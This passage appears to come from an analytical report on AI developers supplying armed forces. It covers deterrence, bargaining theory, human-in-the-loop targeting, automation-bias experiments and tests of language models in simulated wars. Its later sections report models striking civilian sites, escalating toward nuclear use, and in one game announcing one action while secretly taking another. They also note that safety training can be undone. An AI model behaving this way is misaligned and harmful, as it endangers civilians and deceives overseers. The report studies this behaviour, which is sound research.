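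Amodei's argument is mainly about future AI, far stronger than the models that now summarise intercepted messages. Supplying today's models might help armed forces learn to use later ones, but that is a weaker reason. Anthropic also thinks other measures matter more. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

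If the US has a large lead over China in AI, it can let a developer keep some limits on military use without much risk. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who fear a Chinese victory misjudge China's capabilities. Both papers are about slowing AI development in general, but their point also applies to military contracts.

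### The security dilemma

Weapons that one state buys for protection can look to its neighbour like preparation for an attack. The neighbour arms in response, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and both spend more without becoming safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring it and argues that his hostility to China makes an arms race more likely.

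China's government has reacted much as the essay would predict. When Amodei called for an AI slowdown in September 2026, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This is weak evidence about military contracts, since the dispute was over chips, and governments often denounce a rival's plans whatever they privately believe.

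General-purpose AI probably makes the security dilemma worse, because outsiders can't see what a model is for. The same model can plan an evacuation or an invasion, whereas a minefield is plainly defensive. But refusing to supply a democracy slows the arms race only if its rivals respond by doing less. If they would build the same tools anyway, the refusal leaves the democracy weaker.

An arms race alone also doesn't explain why anyone would fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war hurts both sides, so two governments that see it coming should prefer a deal. He then asked what stops them from finding one, and his answer is directly relevant to what intelligence is good for.

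### How better intelligence can prevent a war

Suppose states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, measured on the same scale. A can expect p − a from fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it will concede A any share up to p + b. Both states therefore prefer a deal that gives A between p − a and p + b to war.

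**Example (invented): a deal that depends on an estimate**

Suppose p, A's chance of winning a war, is 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A then wants at least 0.5 from a settlement. How much B will concede depends on how strong B thinks A is.

| B's estimate of A's chance of winning | Most B will concede | Deals better than war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | None |
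| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

If B starts with an estimate of 0.35, no deal is acceptable to both sides. If better intelligence moves the estimate to 0.5, a deal becomes possible, even though the estimate is still somewhat wrong.

A state can't convince a rival that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak state would make the same claim. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect on German leaders, who expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg. States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians by publishing its war plan, because that would have helped them prepare. Spying can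 reveal what diplomacy can't, because officers don't usually write their orders to impress foreign governments.

This is a good argument for intelligence in general, but it supports a developer's sales only in some cases. In the example, B needs better information, so if A is the United States and the developer supplies only American agencies, B's mistake remains. The sales help when the Americans misjudge their opponent. They could also do harm. If a model's confident but mistaken output moved a correct estimate from 0.6 to 0.35, it would prevent a possible deal.

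Intelligence also affects who gains from a deal. Fearon shows that if A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows exactly how much B would concede, A does best to demand all of it, which in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.5. They avoid a war, but A has used its knowledge to coerce B.

Accurate information sometimes makes war more likely. Fearon's second explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal. Suppose B learns that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.3, after subtracting 0.1 for the damage of war. Next year A could demand everything, because B would expect nothing from fighting. A might promise not to, but no court could enforce the promise. Unless A can offer enough today to make up for this, B has a reason to attack first. The decisive lead in AI that Amodei wants for democracies is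 such a shift, and good intelligence would let their rivals foresee it.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed state deters an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate. States protect their weapons by hardening them (such as in reinforced silos), hiding them and building many. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that better computers are making hardening and hiding less effective. Their summary of the research for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

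Mobile missiles and submarines are hard to destroy because an attacker has to find them first. Intelligence agencies do this by combining radar images, intercepted signals and sonar, and AI can speed this up. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may build more of them or prepare to launch at the first warning, which leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. Permitting the use of AI for foreign intelligence could therefore make nuclear war more likely, even if nobody intends a first strike.

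Several specialists think this danger is remote. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker would have to find every weapon at once, because one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

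**Example (invented): finding ten submarines**

If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines at the planned moment, it has only a 35% chance of locating all ten. Even at 99% per submarine, it has about a 10% chance of missing at least one.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews the technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, would improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues instead that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s. That forecast depends on what AI-assisted research might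 achieve, which a review of known technologies can't rule out. Sanchez's conclusion is better supported for submarines in the near term, but it has little bearing on land-based missiles.

Lieber and Press think the US should improve its ability to strike nuclear forces anyway. They argue that this ability could deter enemies and limit damage in a war, and that restraint would achieve little because ordinary warfare relies on the same sensors. Amodei also doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against very powerful AI, and treats this as a reason for democracies to lead. Russia and China could fear an American lead for the same reason and seek the lead themselves.

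A developer could reduce the risk by distinguishing between counting nuclear weapons and tracking them. Governments have long used satellite photographs to count missiles and verify treaties, which reassures both sides. A first strike, by contrast, requires knowing where each launcher is now. The distinction is imperfect because analysts also need recent data to warn of an attack, but a contract could exclude continuous tracking of another state's nuclear forces. No clause that developers have published does this.

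### Speed and the pressure to remove the human

Software can react faster than people, so in some battles the side that waits for human approval will lose.

**Example (invented): two drone forces**

Two equally good forces fight 100 drone duels. If both wait for approval, each wins 50. If only one stops waiting, it wins 80. A force without human approval also makes more mistakes, such as hitting its own troops, which its commanders consider as bad as losing 10 duels. Subtracting those 10 gives these scores:

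| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A removes approval | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

A and B each score 20 more by removing approval, whatever the other does. But if both remove it, each gets 40, instead of the 50 each would get if both kept it.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if commanders considered the mistakes worse than losing 30 duels, they would do better to keep the human whatever the enemy did. A developer that makes its models more reliable reduces those mistakes, and so weakens one of the main reasons for keeping a person in the loop.

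A supervised weapon can also make it easy to remove human approval later, because a new setting or operating procedure may be enough. If officers approved 990 of 1,000 proposals, a commander may conclude that the step only causes delay, although the ten rejections may have prevented serious mistakes. Enemy jamming adds to the pressure, because a weapon that loses its radio link can't receive approval. Hegseth's memorandum may put similar pressure on Pentagon managers, because it orders monthly reports on "operational cycle-time". If that measure includes the time taken to attack, a ten-minute review of a target will make their results look worse.

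Supporters of supervised weapons reply that restraint has worked, since most navies still limit automatic fire to incoming missiles and similar objects. This is evidence for their view, but a gun built to shoot down missiles couldn't have done much else, whereas a general model can be used against new kinds of target.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses the agreement between the US and China that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear mistake would be catastrophic, and acting faster gains little if the other side can still retaliate. Nuclear weapons are therefore the easiest case for restraint, while a battle between drones may be one of the hardest.

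Verification is another obstacle. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that treaties have eliminated whole classes of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring neutrons from the warheads. An AI system has nothing comparable to measure, and a foreign inspector would find it hard to tell whether a drone's approval step was switched on. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their systems without agreeing to limits. These are more realistic in the near term but would do little to stop a state that wanted to cheat.

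AI could also reduce the pressure to remove human approval. If software prepared the evidence so well that an officer could check it in a few seconds, a force that removed approval might win only 60 duels instead of 80. After subtracting 10 for mistakes, it would be no better off than before. This holds only if the officer can properly check the evidence in that time.

Supplying supervised weapons makes unsupervised ones easier to build, but not inevitable. The pressure to shorten or remove human approval is greatest in fast fights between similar forces and much lower for a planned strike on a building, where a ten-minute delay rarely matters. A contract could require the customer to get new permission before doing either.

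### The replacement argument

A developer that accepts most of these worries might still supply the Pentagon on the grounds that, if it refuses, a less careful firm will take the contract. This argument holds only under four conditions:

- Another firm can do the work about as well and about as soon.
- That firm would be less careful about the uses in dispute.
- The careful firm's limits would still work after it signed.
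- Refusing would not lead the customer or other firms to change their behaviour.

The Pentagon is trying to make the first condition true. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells programme managers to design systems so that they can replace components "at commercial velocity". By May 2026 several of Anthropic's competitors had agreements for classified networks, so the Pentagon probably had alternatives for most general tasks. But a supplier that the customer can replace in weeks has little power to insist on limits, so the third condition becomes harder to meet as the first becomes easier.

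**Example (invented): how likely replacement has to be**

Suppose a careful firm's model would contribute to eight wrongful strikes a year, and a careless rival's model to ten. If the careful firm refuses, the expected number is ten multiplied by the chance that the rival supplies its model instead. Supplying the careful firm's model reduces the expected number only if that chance is above 80%. If the firm's safeguards cut its number to five, a chance above 50% is enough. If the safeguards make no difference, supplying the model can't reduce the number. A full comparison would also count any deaths the models prevent.

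The argument also justifies more than its users usually want. Since xAI accepted "all lawful use", the same reasoning implies that Anthropic should stop refusing to support mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If every firm reasons this way, each can use the others as an excuse. Amodei describes a similar problem with the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons. They account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a competitor can save money by dropping them. He concludes that no single company can solve this voluntarily. A law or shared standard would greatly weaken the argument because it would also bind the likely replacements.

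Some philosophers would object even if all four conditions held. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams argued that George is specially responsible for what he does himself, and that comparing outcomes leaves this out. The objection seems stronger when applied to an individual engineer than to a company, because the company's founders chose the business partly to influence how others behave.

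### Tools that could be turned inward

Governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, and some refuse. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that very few people, or "fingers on the button", could control an army of drones. In his June essay, he adds that such an army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes a human in the kill chain as a partial answer to this concern.

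**Example (invented): 10,000 drones and 20 people**

If a government has 10,000 armed drones and each needs its own operator, a leader who wants to use them all against protesters must persuade 10,000 people to obey. If software lets one person approve attacks by 500 drones, a person still approves every attack, but the leader needs only 20 people and can choose them for their loyalty.

A contract that requires human approval protects democracy only if the approval must come from enough independent people. No developer has published a limit on how many weapons one person may control.

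Intelligence tools are even easier to use against a country's own citizens, because the agency only has to give them different data. The NSA did this between 1967 and 1973, when it searched its intercepts of international communications for the names of more than 1,000 Americans, including Martin Luther King. Staff had to read the results, which limited the scale. Amodei warns that powerful AI could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including some who never said so openly.

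He proposes to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This is a reasonable test for particular uses, but it doesn't address the fact that a permitted tool can later serve a forbidden purpose. His June proposals go further. He wants laws to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police, and to stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans. He would also make autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving a court or a legal review panel an off-switch. These would be stronger protections than a company's contract, but the government whose power they limit would have to adopt and obey them.

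Giving the company too much control is also dangerous. If an unelected chief executive could switch off a model during a military operation, he or she would have power over an elected government's defence. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the possible threats. Limits that a company announces before it signs a contract are easier to defend than a veto over individual operations, because the government can look for another supplier before it depends on the model.

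Whether the danger at home outweighs the benefit abroad depends on the country. Independent courts, a free press and real elections make it harder for a government to turn these tools on its own people, but Amodei acknowledges that such safeguards are eroding in some democracies. Because they can weaken after a developer signs a contract, the developer can't settle the matter at signing, and a contract that expires every year would give it a regular chance to reconsider.

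## Experiments on people who supervise machine advice

Researchers have tested how often a person in the loop notices a machine's mistakes, mostly with invented tasks and volunteers, and more recently with trained soldiers.

### The arithmetic of approval

**Example (invented): 1,000 proposed targets**

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets in a month, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. If the officers who review them catch 40% of the mistakes, they reject 20 wrong targets and approve the other 30. If they also approve every correct target, about 3% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 5% without review.

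The number of wrong targets that get through depends on both the catch rate and the volume:

| Targets proposed | Wrong targets | Approved if officers catch 20% | Approved if officers catch 40% | Approved if officers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

If the army goes from 1,000 proposals a month to 5,000, its officers have to catch 88% of the mistakes to keep wrong approvals at 30 a month. Unless the army also adds reviewers, they will have a fifth as much time to review each target.

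*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice, as the officers do 30 times in the example. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, whose experiment with cadets is described below, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

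### Earlier findings with the general public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. They completed five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

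Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Switching was sometimes the right choice, since the advice was often correct. Participants also needed the help, because in the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military staff to differ from the public on this task, but their later work with cadets suggests otherwise.

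Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant, who had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

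When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In those rounds their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than random guessing. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since participants changed their minds 65.1% of the time even with a plain machine that replied through a text box.

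These participants had nothing to check the robot against, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them which answers were right. Their average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100. Deferring to a partner that seems more capable is fairly reasonable in that position. The results therefore apply better to an officer who sees only a machine's verdict than to one who can replay the original video. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

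*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports an older experiment in which participants had even less information. They had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C, but when the researchers said that an AI had identified C, 35% did.

### Cadets and serving personnel

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for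 civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

These rates leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, a cadet would make the same mistake independently in 23 cases, switch to it in about eight more, and catch the other 69 or so. A civilian would catch about 34. These rough estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that a 40% catch rate is plausible. They also suggest that the cadets did better mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft, and less because they resisted bad advice.

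Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Their method probably exaggerates how common aversion was. They counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included those in which the participant was already right and had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

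The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. If officers respond as the cadets did, a developer could help them by providing measured error rates for the task at hand.

For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed short films to 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024. In each film, a stranger appeared near soldiers whom the participant was protecting, and the participant chose whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly affected the participants' decisions. Participants decided correctly in 77.6% of cases with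 clear footage and 69.4% with blurred footage, and they usually felt confident even when they were wrong.

Many of the trainees' mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, trainees who saw clear footage had a 94% chance of deciding correctly about a man in military clothing if he carried a rifle, but only a 32% chance if he carried the camera. A correct label could have saved the man with the camera, but the trainees seem to have ignored it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that this may be because the briefing warned that labels could be wrong. Only 27 people saw the blurred footage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

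In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, and that the team found no automation bias. He warns against relying too much on a single study.

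That result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to computers. But an officer can be averse to AI and still miss its mistakes. For example, one who approves 90% of human proposals and 80% of the AI's may still approve most of the wrong targets the AI proposes.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023 to find out what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey has a similar limit because it measured the officers' attitudes, which may differ from what they would do when given a wrong recommendation.

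### Doctors and language models

The aircraft, missile and film experiments all used scripted advice. A language model can also write a persuasive argument and answer follow-up questions, and the best evidence on how professionals handle such advice comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials.

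The doctors in these trials had much the same role as an officer who approves attacks, and the results suggest that adding an expert does not necessarily make a good model more accurate. The officer may still be needed for other reasons, such as to answer for the attack. Human checking might also be worth more in war, where an enemy may try to deceive the model, than in medicine.

### Which remedies work

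The West Point results give some support for training, since cadets learn about AI and military decisions as part of their education. But training may not explain the results, because the academy selects its students, most of the cadets were men, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time they had probably used far more AI. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and then tested all of them would be much better evidence.

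In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not change how often medical experts gave way to wrong AI advice, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI output. In 29 others, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more hidden features, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

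Explanations can improve or worsen people's judgment of AI advice. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detail removed the gap between human and AI sources and, according to the abstract, made their evaluations more thoughtful. But explanations do harm when they persuade people to trust a wrong recommendation. *AI Consilium* describes research in which explanations containing errors made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. So if an AI identifies a building as a barracks, a link to the original video seems more useful than a fluent paragraph explaining why.

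Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Holbrook and colleagues cite a test in which such methods worked for people planning healthy meals. Yet in their own experiments participants always decided first, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only if people can go back to the evidence afterwards. It also takes up much of the time the software is supposed to save, because each officer has to assess the target from the beginning.

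None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer.

**Example (invented): adding a second officer**

In the first example, one officer approved 30 of the 50 wrong targets. If a second officer independently catches 40% of those 30, 18 get through. If both officers look at the same misleading photograph and make the same mistakes, close to 30 still get through.

The second officer would add most by working from different material, such as the original intercepts, without knowing what the first decided.

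### Errors without a machine

People make many mistakes without any machine. The Australian trainees were wrong in more than a fifth of the clear films, and the West Point cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft in practice. A model that was wrong 5% of the time on the same tasks would beat both groups. The tasks were artificial, so the figures don't estimate how often real targeting staffs make mistakes. Still, to show that its model is dangerous, a developer has to compare the number of wrong targets officers approve when using it with the number they would have chosen without it.

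The answer depends on how many targets they would have attacked. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale by comparing a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day.

**Example (invented): a lower error rate but more mistakes**

Suppose a staff without AI approves 100 targets a year and ten are wrong. A model proposes 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, and 5% are wrong. Officers reject 40% of the wrong targets and approve everything else, including about 548 wrong ones. The error rate among approved targets falls from 10% to about 3%, but the number of mistakes is about 55 times higher.

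If the army instead used the model to check the 100 targets its staff had already chosen, and the model exposed half of the ten mistakes, five would remain. The same software can reduce errors or increase them, depending on whether the army uses it to check its targets or to find more.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Volunteers with nothing at stake may be more careless than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and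 how accountable people are for the result. An officer who could face a court martial may therefore check advice more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

The experiments probably also make people look more alert than they would be at work. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time. A reviewer whose software is right 95% of the time may stop looking for mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate model could therefore lower the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, though they may still approve fewer wrong targets overall. If the share of wrong targets fell from 5% to 1% and the catch rate fell from 40% to 10%, officers would approve nine wrong targets per 1,000 recommended instead of 30.

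The cadets worked alone for about 12 minutes, whereas a command staff works in shifts, with lawyers, rival sources of information and a commander who wants results. Colleagues may catch a mistake that one person would miss, or may all assume that someone else has checked. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than from an operator's bias. An example would be the procedure described in press reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

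The aircraft experiments also did not measure whether people notice what a machine leaves out, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. This gap matters especially when a language model summarises a target file, because the summary might omit that a family has moved in.

Armed forces could measure much of this themselves by planting known false targets among the real proposals during exercises and recording how many of the false ones their officers reject. Some of the false proposals should omit a crucial fact that is in the original material. A developer could make such a test a condition of supplying the model, and ask for another whenever the model or the number of proposals changes substantially.

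## Tests of language models on military and intelligence tasks

Planted false targets would show how many of a model's mistakes officers catch, but not how many it makes. The case for permitting partially autonomous weapons but not fully autonomous ones depends on the model's error rate, yet by March 2026 Anthropic had never tested Claude for either of the two uses it refuses. Outside researchers have tested related abilities, such as knowledge of the law of war and choices in simulated crises, but none of the studies described here measured how often a model picks the wrong target from real sensor data.

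### What the reliability claim requires

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch also determines how accurate a model has to be.

**Example (invented): how much a reviewer helps**

Suppose an army will accept one wrong attack in 1,000. Without a reviewer, the model can be wrong at most once in 1,000 proposals. If officers review the proposals and catch 40% of its mistakes, it can be wrong once in 600, or once in 100 if they catch 90%.

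The West Point results make it plausible that officers would catch 40% of a model's errors. At that rate, few models would be reliable enough for supervised use but too unreliable for autonomous use. The claim that today's models fall in that range therefore depends on either officers catching a much larger share of errors or a much stricter standard for autonomous attacks.

To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, and they should repeat the trials when the model changes.

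### Knowledge of the law of war

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers, based on US military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The newest models tested were mostly small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5 Mini (94.3%) and Claude 4.5 Haiku (93.1%). Even the stronger models did worse on questions about the treatment of prisoners and moral reasoning.

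The test is probably too easy. One sample question is about the limits on an attack that would probably kill or injure 15 civilians. One wrong answer forbids any civilian casualties, the other allows them without restriction, and the correct answer is a careful statement of the proportionality rule. Someone who had never read the rule could guess the correct answer from its tone. The question also doesn't require judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive in a particular attack, as a commander must.

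### A simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested what models do when they choose the targets themselves. Each simulation put six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, the model could choose three actions for each country from a list of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

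Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. To measure harm, Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 expected casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
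|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian sites per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Strikes on dual-use sites per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama struck civilian sites significantly more often than Gemini, while GPT-4o's rate did not clearly differ from either model's. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use sites, which can be lawful targets. Strikes on civilian sites did not differ significantly by region.

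Six countries taking three actions each per turn for 14 turns make up to 252 choices. A program that picked at random would hit about 42 civilian sites, so even Llama avoided them most of the time, but it still hit far too many for a weapon that nobody supervises. Expected casualties also increased over time, so a model that starts a long planning session cautiously may not stay cautious.

The results are less informative about supervised use. Every target in the simulation had a correct label, so an officer could easily have rejected a strike on "civilian hospital". The simulation could not produce a more dangerous mistake, in which the software labels a hospital as a barracks.

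Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. Human players given the same list might also have bombed a power plant or done something worse. All three models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

### Crisis games with older models

Drinkall adapted the method of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's simulations, eight fictional countries, each run by a language model, chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 days. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

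All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 rose the most, from about 10 to 26 on the researchers' escalation scale. In the main results, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely did, but about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. Safety training therefore seems to matter a great deal, although Rivera and colleagues warn that people can undo that training fairly easily. They call the study a proof of concept.

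*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams through a fictional crisis between the US and China near Taiwan. The researchers then asked models to simulate teams of such players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. The more capable models were less like the experts, but this does not mean their choices were worse, because the designers built the game to have no best answer.

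The simulated teams' choices also did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues described every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. Players rarely disagreed in the simulated discussions, which had a "farcical harmony". These results are good evidence against using those models to replace people in wargames, but weaker evidence about the models' advice, because the researchers asked them to imitate a team rather than advise one.

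### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

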